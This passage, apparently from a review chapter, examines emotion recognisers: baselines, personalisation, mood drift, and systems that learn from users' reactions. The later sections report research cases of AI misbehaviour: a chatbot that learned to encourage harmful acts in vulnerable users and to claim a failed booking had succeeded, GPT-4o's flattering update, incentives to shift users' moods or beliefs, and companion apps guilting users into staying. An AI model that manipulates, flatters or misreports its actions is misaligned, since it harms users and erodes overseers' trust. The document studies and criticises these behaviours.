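Most of these tests used observers' labels, but Coles, Perz and colleagues (2025) used people's own reports in *Big team science reveals promises and limitations of machine learning efforts*. Twelve research teams completed their competition to predict how people felt from bodily signals, using data from 30 volunteers recruited at a German research institute.

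Each volunteer watched eight videos lasting two or three minutes, two each for fear, boredom, relaxation and amusement. They used a joystick throughout to rate their feelings from unpleasant to pleasant and from calm to activated, on nine-point scales. Sensors recorded their heart activity, pulse, breathing, sweating and skin temperature, along with the activity of three muscles, including those that raise the lip corners and lower the brows.

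The teams could use any method, but the organisers tested all of them in the same four ways. They compared each team's predictions with random guesses and with a simple rule that needs no sensors and always predicts the average rating from the training data. The teams beat random guessing in all 48 tests but beat the rule in only 22.

| What was new in the test | Teams that beat the average rating |
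|---|---|
| The people | 7 of 12 |
| The time (later parts of the same videos) | 7 of 12 |
| The emotion | 5 of 12 |
| The video (the second one for the same emotion) | 3 of 12 |

Three-quarters of the teams did no better than a constant guess when the video changed, even though they had trained on another video meant to evoke the same emotion. This fits Barrett's view that the body may respond quite differently from one instance of fear to another. A recogniser that has learned how fear of one thing affects the pulse may be of little use for detecting fear of something else.

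The results don't settle that question. One team predicted feelings more accurately for new people than for later moments in the same videos, and another team found the opposite. Someone who saw only the first team's results might conclude that bodies respond alike and that situations matter more, which is the reverse of what the second team's results might suggest. For this reason, Coles and colleagues warn against drawing theoretical conclusions from any single model.

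They also tested how much three of the most promising models relied on the body sensor readings by replacing the readings with random noise and running the models again. Predictions got worse in all but one of the twelve tests, so the models had learned something from the readings. But the real readings improved predictions by at most 0.33 points on the nine-point scale. These volunteers were sitting still in a laboratory, whereas a wristband worn on the way to work would have to distinguish stress from the effects of climbing stairs.

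### How much the situation adds

The best defence of general-purpose recognisers is that most of them are given very little information. People would also make many mistakes if they saw only a cropped face or a pulse graph. When Le Mau and colleagues gave people an actor's face together with the scene he was playing, they judged his emotion mostly from the scene. A model that also had data on the surroundings, the conversation and what had just happened might work well on a stranger without months of personal data.

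In *Tracking the affective state of unseen persons* (2019), the psychologists Zhimin Chen and David Whitney measured how much people can learn about someone's feelings from the situation alone. They masked one character's face and body in silent videos and asked viewers to rate continuously how pleasant or unpleasant, and how calm or activated, that character felt. The viewers largely agreed with one another, and their ratings closely followed those of other viewers who could see the character.

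Another group saw the character but not the surroundings. By comparing the groups, Chen and Whitney found that the surroundings supplied information that the face and body did not. Many of the clips came from Hollywood films, whose directors arrange scenes to make the characters' feelings clear, but the result also held for home videos and documentaries. In all of them, though, viewers' answers were compared with what other viewers thought, because nobody had asked the hidden people how they felt.

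Models also benefit from context, though less so far. Naini and colleagues report that combining models of sound with models of text worked well in the podcast competition. The winning team's systems that used only sound had macro-F1 scores of 0.39 and 0.40 on clips the team had set aside, while those that combined a speech model called WavLM with the words scored between 0.41 and 0.44. The systems differed in other ways too, so the words may not explain the whole gain.

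Depending on the benchmark, a speaker's words can seem far more useful for recognising emotion than they would be in a real conversation, or useless. In the eNTERFACE collection, actors spoke sentences written to express a particular emotion. When Zhang and colleagues asked Qwen2-Audio to write down the words before choosing an emotion, its macro-F1 on this collection rose from 40 to 60. The same instruction lowered its macro-F1 from 66 to 20 on CREMA-D, where actors say the same sentences in every emotion, so the words don't indicate which one is being expressed.

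Transcribing the words first improved Qwen2-Audio's results on six of seven collections of natural speech, but worsened those of a second language model, Audio Flamingo 3, on all seven. Asking for a description of the voice as well almost never helped either model. Both are small by current standards, with about seven billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues note that larger models may be better at combining clues, so these results don't establish the limit of what a language model can do with context.

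Using more kinds of input doesn't guarantee better transfer either. *SpEmoC* (2026) introduces a benchmark that combines several kinds of signal. A model trained on it had a macro-F1 of 52.7 on the benchmark's test data but only 26.6 on MELD, where a model trained on MELD scored 38.6.

### Agreeing with observers or with the person

A model that uses context may learn to judge people much as a thoughtful observer would. In an early sign of this, Zhang and colleagues found that language models without extra training were worse than specialised ones at choosing the most popular label, but their answers reflected how listeners disagreed. If some listeners hear sadness in a clip and others hear anger, a model that divides its answer between the two predicts how people will hear the clip better than one that chooses only one emotion.

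Observers can be a weak standard, though. In *EMONET-FACE*, Schuhmann, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2025) asked people with psychology degrees to rate 2,500 pictures of faces for 40 emotions and related states. Pairs of raters averaged 0.20 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. By a similar measure, they agreed fairly well about elation (0.58) and anger (0.46) but not at all about interest or concentration. The team reports that its own models, trained to match these experts, reached the level of a human expert and outperformed their rivals. Reaching that level means the models agreed with the experts about as weakly as the experts agreed with one another.

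An image generator made all the faces in this benchmark, so there were no real feelings behind the expressions. Expert-level performance on it therefore doesn't show whether a model can recognise what a person feels.

A small calculation shows how far the two standards can diverge. Suppose a model's ratings have a correlation of 0.8 with observers' ratings, and observers' ratings have a correlation of 0.5 with what people say they feel. If the model has learned nothing about the feeling beyond what the observers' ratings contain, then

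r(model, feeling) = r(model, observers) × r(observers, feeling) = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

Suppose a model's scores correlate at 0.8 with observers' ratings of emotion, and those ratings correlate at 0.5 with what people report feeling. The company selling the model could truthfully advertise the 0.8, but if the model captures nothing about self-reports beyond what the observers' ratings capture, it would account for only 16% of the variation in what people report. The true figure could be higher if the model uses cues the observers missed, or lower if it reproduces their biases. In principle, the model's correlation with self-reports could be anywhere from −0.12 to 0.92. Only testing the model against self-reports can narrow this range, although self-reports are also imperfect.

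### Which mistakes remain

Context is most useful for correcting the base rate. A model that detects a quarrel from audio can raise the probability that a scowl means anger from 16% to 78%, as in the earlier example. A model with only images of the face can't make this correction. Context can also reveal other causes of an expression, such as sun in someone's eyes or small print, and separate feelings that look alike on the face, as the tennis players' bodies did.

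Information about the situation doesn't correct for differences between individuals. In the same quarrel, the right probability that a scowl meant anger was 41% for Nora, who scowls at everything, and 97% for Emil, who hardly ever scowls. A model given information about the quarrel but not about either person will assign both of them 78%. It will also miss causes outside the immediate situation, such as bad news from home that someone hasn't told his colleagues about.

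People can also react differently to the same event. A widower whose wife suffered for years may feel mainly relief at her funeral. A model trained on observers' judgements will probably classify him as sad because of the coffin and the black clothes, as most observers would. Showing the model more of the funeral would increase its confidence in the wrong label.

Giving a model more context also requires recording more, including the words and faces of people who never agreed to take part. An employee might accept a camera that checks whether she is smiling but object to one that also records her conversations. Any gain in accuracy would have to justify the intrusion.

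## What personalisation gains and what changing moods undo

Training on personal data can adjust an emotion recogniser for how often each person scowls. But a personalised model may score well just by learning someone's usual mood, which doesn't help it detect unusual ones. The patterns it learned may also be wrong a few months later.

### Better for seven people out of ten

*Personalization of Affective Models Using Classical Machine Learning* (2024) compares personal and general models using video of people watching short film clips. The researchers described each frame by 51 features, such as action units, gaze and head position. For each of ten people, they trained personal models on that person's frames alone, and general models on frames from all ten. The personal models did better for seven of the ten.

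The gains were modest. The team tried three machine learning methods, and personalising raised the average F1 score by 0.9 points for the most accurate method and 6.0 points for the least accurate. The best general model scored 91.8%, which was higher than the personal versions of the other two methods, so choosing a good method mattered about as much as personalising it. (The general models had already seen earlier frames of everyone in the test. On strangers they would probably have done worse, and personalisation would have looked better.)

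When the team plotted the remaining three people's frames, those with different labels overlapped. Participant 39 looked much the same in "happy" frames as in "neutral" ones, and a model learns very little from more data on a face that hardly moves. The general model had learned from faces whose happy and neutral expressions were easier to tell apart, and it did better.

This problem probably affects more than three in ten people. The researchers chose the ten people, out of 43 originally recorded, who had enough frames for at least two emotions. Many of the others looked neutral most of the time.

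The source of the labels is also unclear. According to the paper, participants picked them from a list of nine emotions. But the models sorted frames into classes such as happy, sad and neutral, and "neutral" was not on that list. It was one of six outputs of a commercial emotion recognition program that had analysed the same videos. If the labels came from that program, a score of 90% mainly shows that the models could reproduce its output, and is weak evidence that they recognised what anyone felt.

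### Beating a person's own average

Studies that predict mood using data from phones and watches usually ask people how they feel. But a model can get a low error just by learning each person's usual answer.

DeMasi, Kording and Recht (2017), in *Meaningless comparisons lead to false optimism in medical machine learning*, proposed comparing each model with a rule that always predicts the person's own usual state. They called the difference user lift:

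user lift = error of the person's usual state − error of the model

They calculated it for models that predicted stress or happiness from phone location data, using two public datasets from American universities, StudentLife and Friends and Family. The table shows how often each prediction was wrong when the answer was yes or no.

| Prediction | Always the person's usual answer | Personal model | User lift |
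|---|---|---|---|
| Stress (StudentLife) | 29.2% | 29.1% | 0.1 |
| Happiness (Friends and Family) | 16.5% | 18.7% | −2.2 |
| Stress (Friends and Family) | 25.2% | 23.4% | 1.8 |

None of the lifts, meaning the personal models' gains over a personal baseline, was significantly above zero. Yet the same models easily beat models trained on everyone, so a researcher who made only that comparison would have reported a success. For some measures of mood, people's own averages accounted for more than 80% of the variation across the whole group. About 77% of the studies that DeMasi and colleagues reviewed gave no personal baseline. *Mobile Phone-Based Unobtrusive Ecological Momentary Assessment of Day-to-Day Mood* had already reported in 2016 that its personalised models were right 55% to 76% of the time, less often than naive guesses.

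Nine years later, Hammelrath, Rane and colleagues (2026) found much the same result in *Comparing personalized and population-based models for predicting momentary negative affect*. They followed 242 patients with depression, anxiety and related disorders for two weeks. Eight times a day, an app asked the patients how sad, anxious, irritable or guilty they felt. The models used data on heart rate, steps, location, weather and time of day. The researchers trained them on the first 80% of each patient's answers and tested them on the last 20%.

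| Prediction | Average error on a scale from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|
| The average of all patients | 0.943 |
| Best general model without personal details | 0.932 |
| The patient's own average | 0.600 |
| Best personalised model | 0.596 |

The personalised model's error was 36% lower than the general model's, but less than 1% lower than that of simply predicting the patient's own average. The team hoped that such predictions could one day trigger support, such as a breathing exercise, at a bad moment. A patient's average can't identify such moments because it is always the same, and the best model was hardly more accurate.

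These studies didn't use faces, which may reveal more about a person's current mood than step counts do. Anyone who fits a recogniser to Nora's face should still check that it does better than always guessing her most common emotion.

### Testing on later days

Developers can also overstate a personal model's accuracy by choosing the test moments at random. Many of them will then fall within minutes of a training moment, when the person was in the same room and the same mood. Users only need predictions for new days, so holding out a whole day is a more realistic test. *Monitoring and Prediction of Mood in Elderly People during Daily Life Activities* (2026) reports that personal models were clearly less accurate when researchers held out one whole day instead of a random quarter of the data.

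*Take it Personally* (Kunc, Kazienko and Saganowski, 2026) used a strict version of this test. Its 24 participants wore smartwatches that recorded their pulse, and an app asked from time to time whether they had just felt an intense emotion. The team trained on the first 30% of each person's days, used the next 20% to choose settings, and tested on the remaining half.

Models trained only on other people's data had F1 scores of 0.42 to 0.44, worse than random guessing at 0.49, while personal models reached 0.54. Including personal data gave the best score for 19 of the 24 people, which is good evidence that personalisation helps on later days. But 0.54 is still a poor score. The same kind of network, using the same signal, could tell whether people were moving with an F1 of 0.87, so the sensor wasn't the problem.

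Models trained on the person's data mixed with everyone else's scored only 0.44 to 0.47. These scores don't rule out combining the two, because each person's answers were a tiny part of the mixture. The team didn't test partial pooling, which gives a person's answers more weight as their number grows.

A larger dataset, *EmoPhone* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), contains 53,139 reports from 282 Korean students, collected over about four weeks in each of three years. The models used phone and watch data to predict whether a report would be high or low. In the test on later days, "high" meant above the student's own earlier median, so knowing the student's usual level helped little.

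Each score below is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen high moment above a randomly chosen low one, so guessing scores 0.5. The scores are averaged over pleasantness, activation, stress and how disturbed students felt in what they were doing.

| Test | Best average score |
|---|---|
| Later days of the same students | 0.598 |
| New students in the same year | 0.568 |
| A different year | 0.542 |

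Of the feelings that students rated only in the third year, anger was the easiest to predict on later days, with a score of 0.673. Methods that adapt to new data without labels looked promising on new students, averaging 0.571, but fell to 0.529 on a different year, slightly below ordinary models. This drop can't be attributed to time alone, because most of the students and some of the sensors and questions also differed from year to year.

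*Camera-based implicit mind reading by capturing higher-order semantic dynamics of human gaze* (2025) tracked a gaze-based recogniser for 17 days, with more encouraging results. In one group, its score rose slightly over the first five days, from 70.2% to 71.1%, and personal models usually beat the general one. However, the scene in front of the participants stayed the same, and a steady score over five days doesn't show what happens when someone's mood changes for a month.

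### How a mood changes the signal

A mood that lasts for weeks can cause several kinds of error in a recogniser fitted to one person. The simplest comes from a change in how much the person expresses. A tired man may scowl at every email, and a woman with depression may stop smiling at jokes she still finds fairly funny.

The feeling that goes with an expression can change too. In a good month, most of a teacher's smiles may come from amusement. In a bad one, she may smile just as often, mainly so that her pupils don't worry. A camera would record no difference in her smiling, but her smiles would be much weaker evidence of amusement.

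A mood can also change how people label their feelings. After six weeks of overwork, someone may report feeling "fine" in a state they would have called "stressed" on holiday. Kunc and colleagues give an example over a longer period, in which a person might give finding five dollars the highest possible rating and later give winning the lottery the same rating. If a person's standard has changed, the predictions of a model fitted to their old answers will not match their new ones, even when the face and the feeling are unchanged.

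The best evidence on how differently people's faces change comes from *Day-to-day dynamics of facial emotion expressions in posttraumatic stress disorder* (Ringwald, Feltman and colleagues, 2025), which studied 112 people who had responded to the World Trade Center disaster and still had raised symptoms. Every day for 90 days, they rated their symptoms and recorded a video of three to ten minutes about their experiences, producing 8,953 videos. Commercial software measured how strongly each video showed seven expressions, including neutral, as well as overall facial activity and head movement.

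The team fitted a separate model to each person to estimate which expressions rose or fell with that person's symptoms on the same day, and which came a day before or after a change in symptoms. About four in five people had at least one reliable link between expressions and symptoms, but the links differed greatly from person to person.

| Pattern | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| More expressive when symptoms were worse | 17% |
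| Less expressive when symptoms were worse | 22% |
| More in some respects and less in others | 44% |
| No reliable link | 17% |

No particular link between expressions and symptoms was common. For 5% of people, symptoms were worse the day after they showed more anger than usual, and for 6%, the day after they showed less. On bad days, one person moved their head less and looked more neutral, while another moved more and had livelier expressions.

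Ringwald and colleagues found that people's expressions change with their symptoms in different ways, so a developer can't correct for bad days with one adjustment for everybody, such as expecting all faces to go flat. The correction has to be personal as well. But they studied symptoms and expressions, and were careful not to treat an "angry" face as a sign that someone felt angry. They also fitted each model with a single pattern for the whole 90 days, so the study doesn't show whether one person's pattern would be the same a year later.

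### Emil gets tired

In the earlier example, Emil was angry in 5% of his moments. He scowled in 35% of those and in 1% of the others, so a scowl meant anger 65% of the time. Suppose a developer uses these figures to fit a recogniser to Emil, and Emil then sleeps badly for a month. He is no angrier, but he now scowls in 20% of the moments when he isn't angry.

The last column shows a different bad month, in which he is angry four times as often, but each emotion is as likely to make him scowl as before.

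| | Usual month | Tired month | Irritable month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry moments out of 2,000 | 100 | 100 | 400 |
| Scowls in angry moments (35%) | 35 | 35 | 140 |
| Scowls in other moments | 19 (1%) | 380 (20%) | 16 (1%) |
| All scowls | 54 | 415 | 156 |
| Probability that a scowl means anger | 65% | 8% | 90% |

The fitted recogniser estimates a 65% chance that a scowl means anger in all three months. In the tired month, that is about eight times too high, because only 35 of the 415 scowls were angry. If it counted every scowl as anger, it would make 380 false reports of anger that month.

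The general-purpose recogniser would still have estimated the probability at 16%, so it would work better for Emil than the personalised one while he is tired.

### When the system supplies its own labels

The recogniser can't adjust itself correctly from new recordings of Emil's scowls alone. It can easily detect that he is scowling more, but he scowls more in both bad months, and the correct probability falls in one and rises in the other.

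Suppose the system keeps its old scowling rates of 35% and 1% and updates only its estimate of how often Emil is angry, by adding up the probabilities of anger it has assigned. In the tired month, it gives 65% to each of the 415 scowls and about 3% to each of the other 1,585 moments, which comes to about 322 angry moments, or 16%. With this new base rate, Bayes' rule raises the probability that a scowl means anger from 65% to 87%.

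If Emil stays equally tired, the next update puts him at 27% angry and the probability for a scowl at 93%. The figures settle when

0.35 × a + 0.01 × (1 − a) = 0.2075

where a is the estimated share of angry moments and 0.2075 is the share of moments in which he scowls. This gives a = 58%, and the system becomes 98% sure that a scowl means anger. Emil is still angry 5% of the time, and the right answer is still 8%. The system has explained every extra scowl as extra anger, because that was the only explanation it allowed. If it had adjusted the scowling rate in calm moments instead, it would have handled the tired month well and got the irritable one wrong.

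Real systems can make a similar mistake. Many store the user's recent frames with the labels the system gave them, and compare new frames with the stored ones. One wrongly labelled frame can then attract others like it. Sharafi, Zeeshan and colleagues tried to keep such errors out with three checks in *Test-Time Adaptation via Cache Personalization for Facial Expression Recognition in Videos* (2026). Their system stores a frame only if its label agrees with most of the recent frames and with a fixed set of labelled examples from similar-looking people. It also checks its own confidence, storing confident cases under their label, using moderately uncertain ones only as evidence against the least likely label, and discarding the rest.

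These checks should catch a blink or a blurred frame, but probably not Emil's tired scowl. The scowl lasts, so it matches the recent frames, and it resembles other people's angry faces, so it matches the fixed examples. The system also labels it with high confidence.

In a follow-up, *Test-Time Adaptation with Online Personalized Energy-Based Cache* (2026), the same group warns that a system's memory can fill up with confident but wrong labels. The new system generates examples of each possible answer from the current video, so that one answer can't dominate just because the system has stored it more often. It also rejects frames that are very uncertain or add nothing new.

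Self-labelling brings some benefit in the short run. In the follow-up's tests, an earlier method that fills its memory this way was right 71.4% of the time on pain, 69.7% on stress and 65.2% on ambivalence, against 69.7%, 67.0% and 60.4% for a comparable model that didn't adapt. But these tests measure how well a method adjusts to a new face, so the gain of two to five points doesn't show that it can also adjust when a familiar person's mood changes.

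High confidence can also mislead. *Disentangled Source-Free Personalization for Facial Expression Recognition with Neutral Target Data* (2025) describes artificial pain images that often looked neutral but still passed a check for reliable labels. A system trained on them may start to mistake neutral faces for pain.

### What recalibration costs the user

The obvious answer is to ask Emil again, but repeated requests can be a burden. The clearest evidence comes from a study of facial gestures, deliberate movements that people use as commands. For *AdaptaFace*, Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people with motor impairments caused by conditions such as cerebral palsy and spinal cord injury. Many found it tiring and frustrating to demonstrate their movements repeatedly, especially when fatigue, posture or their condition on the day changed how they moved. One said the system missed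 her expressions "unless I exaggerate them, which is tiring".

The burden was often heaviest for people whose movements differed most from the standard ones. A general-purpose recogniser also works worst for them, so they may have to put in the most effort to get personalisation even though they have the most to gain from it.

AdaptaFace reduces the work of personalisation by leaving the recogniser unchanged. A user records a comfortable gesture, such as a slight pout, and the system subtly alters the camera image so that the recogniser detects a movement it already knows. In a test with 16 people with motor impairments, the share of actions they completed rose from 59.7% to 90.5%. Some liked having several gestures so they could switch when one became tiring. The sessions lasted 30 to 60 minutes, and Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the recorded gestures still worked after someone's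 condition changed.

A recogniser is harder to calibrate for emotions than for gestures. A user who decides that a pout means "zoom in" can see at once whether the picture gets bigger. Emil never decided what his scowl means, and he gets no immediate sign when the recogniser misreads it. Somebody has to ask him how he feels, when he may not want to talk.

Even paid volunteers don't always keep answering. Ringwald and colleagues offered five dollars for each daily video and survey, and their staff contacted people who fell behind, but 46 of 167 participants had too few usable recordings to analyse. Hammelrath and colleagues excluded 123 of 403 patients because they answered too few prompts in two weeks. Kunc and colleagues set aside half of each person's days for testing, partly because they expected fewer answers as the study went on. An ordinary customer with a new watch will probably give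 up sooner. If people answer least when they are exhausted or low, the system will also have the fewest labels for those moods, which it already has the least information about.

### Keeping a recogniser up to date

Developers can reduce the number of questions by choosing when to ask. Prompts at random moments would rarely catch Emil angry, but a prompt just after a scowl tests the estimate that has become wrong, which is the chance that he is angry when he scowls. If he answers five times in a row that he isn't angry, that counts against the old model. Five such answers would have a probability of about 0.5% if the chance were still 65%, compared with 64% if it had fallen to 8%. In the tired month he scowls about once every five moments, so the system could detect the change quickly.

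If the system asks about his mood only after he scowls, it will miss anger that he shows in other ways, such as going quiet, so it would also need to ask a few times at random. It also relies on his answers, but he may deny being angry when he is, and the prompt itself may have caused some of the anger.

A second remedy is to give recent answers more weight. With a half-life of h days, an answer that is d days old gets the weight

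weight = 0.5^(d ÷ h)

Suppose that every day for months, Emil has answered one question after a scowl, and then his sleep gets worse. The table compares two half-lives. The last column gives the standard error when the true figure stays at 65%.

| Half-life | Estimate two weeks into the tired month (correct: 8%) | Standard error in a usual month |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 23% | 11 points |
| 28 days | 48% | 5 points |

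With the shorter half-life, the estimate adjusts to his changes faster but fluctuates more, because it relies on the equivalent of only about 20 answers instead of 80. It also gives little weight to answers from his usual month, which the system will need again once he sleeps better. Kunc and colleagues leave open how many days, months or years of data a personal model should keep. The answer probably differs from person to person, since some people's moods last for days and others' for months.

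A system could instead keep all its data until it detects a change. The jump in Emil's scowling, from 2.7% of moments to 21%, would be obvious within a day or two. It would be a sign that the system's figures may be out of date and that it is a good time to ask him, but it wouldn't show whether he is tired or irritable. A detector that uses only the face would also miss the change in the teacher, who smiles as often as before but for a different reason. The system can detect that change only by comparing its predictions with her answers.

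Until it has those answers, the system can fall back on the general model, which at least brings Emil's 65% down to 16%, or it can abstain and give no answer. Abstaining only when confidence is low won't work here, because an outdated model can still have high confidence, as when the one that updated itself on Emil's scowls reached 98%. A better rule would also depend on how long ago he last confirmed a prediction and whether his behaviour has changed since.

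A recogniser that gives no answer whenever someone's behaviour is unusual will give none during much of a depressive episode, even though the person's doctor may have wanted it for such episodes. The doctor would need to know that the system has stopped giving answers, and not take their absence to mean that the patient is well.

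## What happens when a system keeps learning from a user's reactions

When a recogniser misreads Emil's tired scowl, it outputs a wrong number. If a companion or tutoring app uses that number to choose its next reply, the mistake also affects Emil, and his reaction to the reply becomes the next piece of training data.

A system that keeps learning from a user's reactions runs in a loop. It acts, for example by telling a joke, and records the user's reaction, such as a smile. It turns the reaction into a score, then adjusts itself to do more of whatever scored well. Engineers call the score a reward and this kind of training reinforcement learning.

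*All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) describes a system that learns directly from a simulated user's emotions. After each of the system's replies, a program that plays the user produces an answer and an emotion. The reply earns 1 point if the emotion is positive, 0 if it is neutral and −1 if it is negative. The training compares several possible replies to the same message, so a reply is not judged worse just because the user was already angry.

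A system that learns from a user's reactions can learn the wrong thing even if it reads every expression correctly. A student may smile at a tutor who gives her the answer and frown at one who makes her work it out, so a tutor rewarded for smiles will learn to give answers, even though she needs to learn algebra. *Artificial Emotion* (2025), a survey, makes a similar criticism of chatbots trained on people's ratings, which learn which comforting phrases get high marks but not whether the comfort helped. The choice of reward affects what a system learns. In *RLVER* (2025), chatbots learn from the emotion scores of simulated users. One version of the simulated user cheers up at general encouragement, while a more demanding version responds well only to replies that address its problem.

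A system may also adapt to a passing mood and keep treating someone as it did in their worst week. Or it may change the user's mood or opinions, if some moods or opinions make people easier to please.

### Comfort and challenge

Suppose an app answers Nora's complaints about work with either comfort or a challenge, such as asking what would happen if she said no to her boss. Suppose also that it always correctly detects whether a reply pleased her. Over two weeks when Nora's mood is low, the app tries each kind of reply 20 times. Comfort pleases her 14 times and challenge 6 times, so the app estimates their success rates at 70% and 30% and chooses comfort.

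Nora then recovers. Comfort now pleases her only 40% of the time, and challenge would please her 60% of the time. The app averages all its data and always picks the reply with the higher estimate. After n more comforting replies, its expected estimate for comfort is

comfort = (14 + 0.4 × n) ÷ (20 + n)

| Comforting replies since she recovered | Estimate for comfort | Estimate for challenge |
|---|---|---|
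| 0 | 70% | 30% |
| 20 | 55% | 30% |
| 100 | 45% | 30% |
| 500 | 41% | 30% |

The estimate for comfort falls towards 40% but stays above 30%, so the app probably won't try challenge again. A long run of bad luck could push the estimate below 30%, but if the replies are independent, the chance of that ever happening is less than one in a thousand.

More data won't help, because all of it is about comforting replies. Emil's outdated recogniser was easy to correct by asking him whether he was angry. But asking Nora whether she liked the app's last reply will never show that she would prefer a different kind, even if she always answers truthfully.

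If the app tracked recent replies separately, it could still detect within a few dozen of them that comfort's success rate had dropped from 70% to 40%. The drop wouldn't show that challenge had become more successful, but it would be a good reason to try challenge again.

### When changing the user pays

In the same figures, the best reply pleases Nora 70% of the time when she is low but only 60% when she is well. An app that considers only its next reply can't exploit this difference. But an app that plans weeks ahead will score best by keeping her low if its replies affect how quickly she recovers, even though nobody designed it to do this.

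Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, worked out the mathematics of such cases. Standard reinforcement learning assumes that a person's preferences are fixed. In their version, the value of an action depends on the person's current state θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the system's actions can change that state. If each action a counts according to how the person feels about it at the time, the system maximises (leaving out the surroundings, which the full formula includes)

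total reward = Σ R(θₜ, aₜ)

where t is the time step. In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He hates the first one, which costs 100 points, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each later one at 100. The total is zero after two steps and 100 after three, so a system that plans at least three steps ahead should convert him.

Judging everything by Bob's original preferences protects him if he starts out sceptical. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will steer him back to those beliefs whenever he begins to doubt them. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Retraining the system from time to time may not help, because the converted Bob will ask for more of the same. Planning less far ahead removes some of the incentive to influence him, but clickbait is rewarded immediately, and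 only a system that plans further ahead would take into account the trust it loses.

They compared eight possible objectives, including these. Each could either reward unwanted influence or make the system so cautious that doing nothing was often its best option. The examples are toy models with invented numbers, so they show that such incentives can arise, but not how often they do.

### Learning from approval

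In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on language models. They took a small chatbot that already had safety training, and had other language models play its users. In each round, the simulated users reacted to the chatbot's replies, and the team trained it on the conversations that got especially good or bad feedback.

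Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The chatbot encouraged simulated therapy clients who wanted to take drugs or steal. When a booking tool failed, the chatbot claimed to have booked the ticket, because users gave bad feedback when it admitted the error.

The team then made only 2% of the therapy clients vulnerable. These clients rewarded harmful encouragement, while the rest rewarded good advice. The chatbot learned to use clients' background information to give harmful encouragement to the 2% and good advice to everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this chatbot and the original model.

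Neither of the two remedies they tried was reliable. Adding safety examples did little, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying and began talking users out of their trips instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of their simulated users behaved unrealistically. But a milder problem affected real users five months later, in late April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

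OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and several other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update anyway. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". This account is the company's own early diagnosis. OpenAI has since added tests for flattery to its release process.

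Later research supports the suspicion that quick approval is a poor measure of what is good for someone. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for exchanges that might distort users' beliefs, replace their value judgements or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common type appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with at least moderate potential for such harm got a thumbs-up more often than average. Some users who had sent messages written by Claude later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

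*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports more direct evidence from experiments. People who used a flattering AI rated its answers more highly than people who used a non-flattering one did, so a system that learned from those ratings would have learned to flatter. The people who used the flattering AI also trusted it more, were more inclined to return to it and were less willing to repair a conflict with another person.

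Developers are also starting to use reactions that people don't intend as ratings. *WildReward* (2026) trains a reward model on the attitudes that users show in their next message. "Interesting, then what happens if we scale it?" counts as positive engagement, while a plain next question counts as neutral unless a check of the answer's quality changes the score. This method collects much more feedback than rating buttons do, but during Nora's low fortnight it would favour comfort just as strongly.

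### What warmth costs

If the loop reinforces whatever people like at first, it will probably make chatbots warmer. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted one language model's internal signals to make five versions, from cold and formal to very friendly. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version for short conversations every weekday for four weeks.

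In the first conversation, people found the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. But over the month, people became sadder when the conversations ended, especially with the friendly versions. Four weeks of use did not discernibly improve their mental or social health. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences developers typically use for training overestimate how much people will like friendly behaviour in the long run.

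Training a model to be warm can also make it less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote chatbots' replies from real conversations in a warmer style and trained five models on the rewritten replies. They then asked the models questions about medicine, general knowledge and conspiracy theories, sometimes adding a sentence about the user's feelings.

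| What the message contained | Extra errors by the warm models |
|---|---|
| The question only | 7.4 percentage points |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 percentage points |
| The question and an expression of deference to the model | 5.2 percentage points |

Anger and happiness made no significant difference. In one example, a user who feels down about everything says he thinks the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathises and agrees. Models trained on colder versions of the same replies were about as accurate as the originals or better, so the training process itself didn't cause the problem. Most of the warm models kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer could easily miss it.

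The questions were test prompts, and no system was learning from anyone's reactions. The results still matter for a companion that becomes warmer when it detects sadness, because it may become less accurate just when the user is most vulnerable.

### Companion apps and goodbyes

Companion apps sell friendship, romance or emotional support, and most earn more when people stay longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six popular apps responded when a user said goodbye. GPT-4o played the users, chatting briefly before saying it had to leave. In 37% of 1,200 farewells, the app tried to keep the user there with guilt, a hint of something they would miss, or a plea such as "I exist solely for you. Please don't leave". According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), five of the six apps used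 such tactics.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested the tactics on 3,300 American adults in controlled chats. After people said goodbye, manipulative replies increased engagement by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment. A system that counted extra messages as success would learn to use tactics that annoy its users. In the last experiment, the same tactics also made people more likely to say they would stop using the app.

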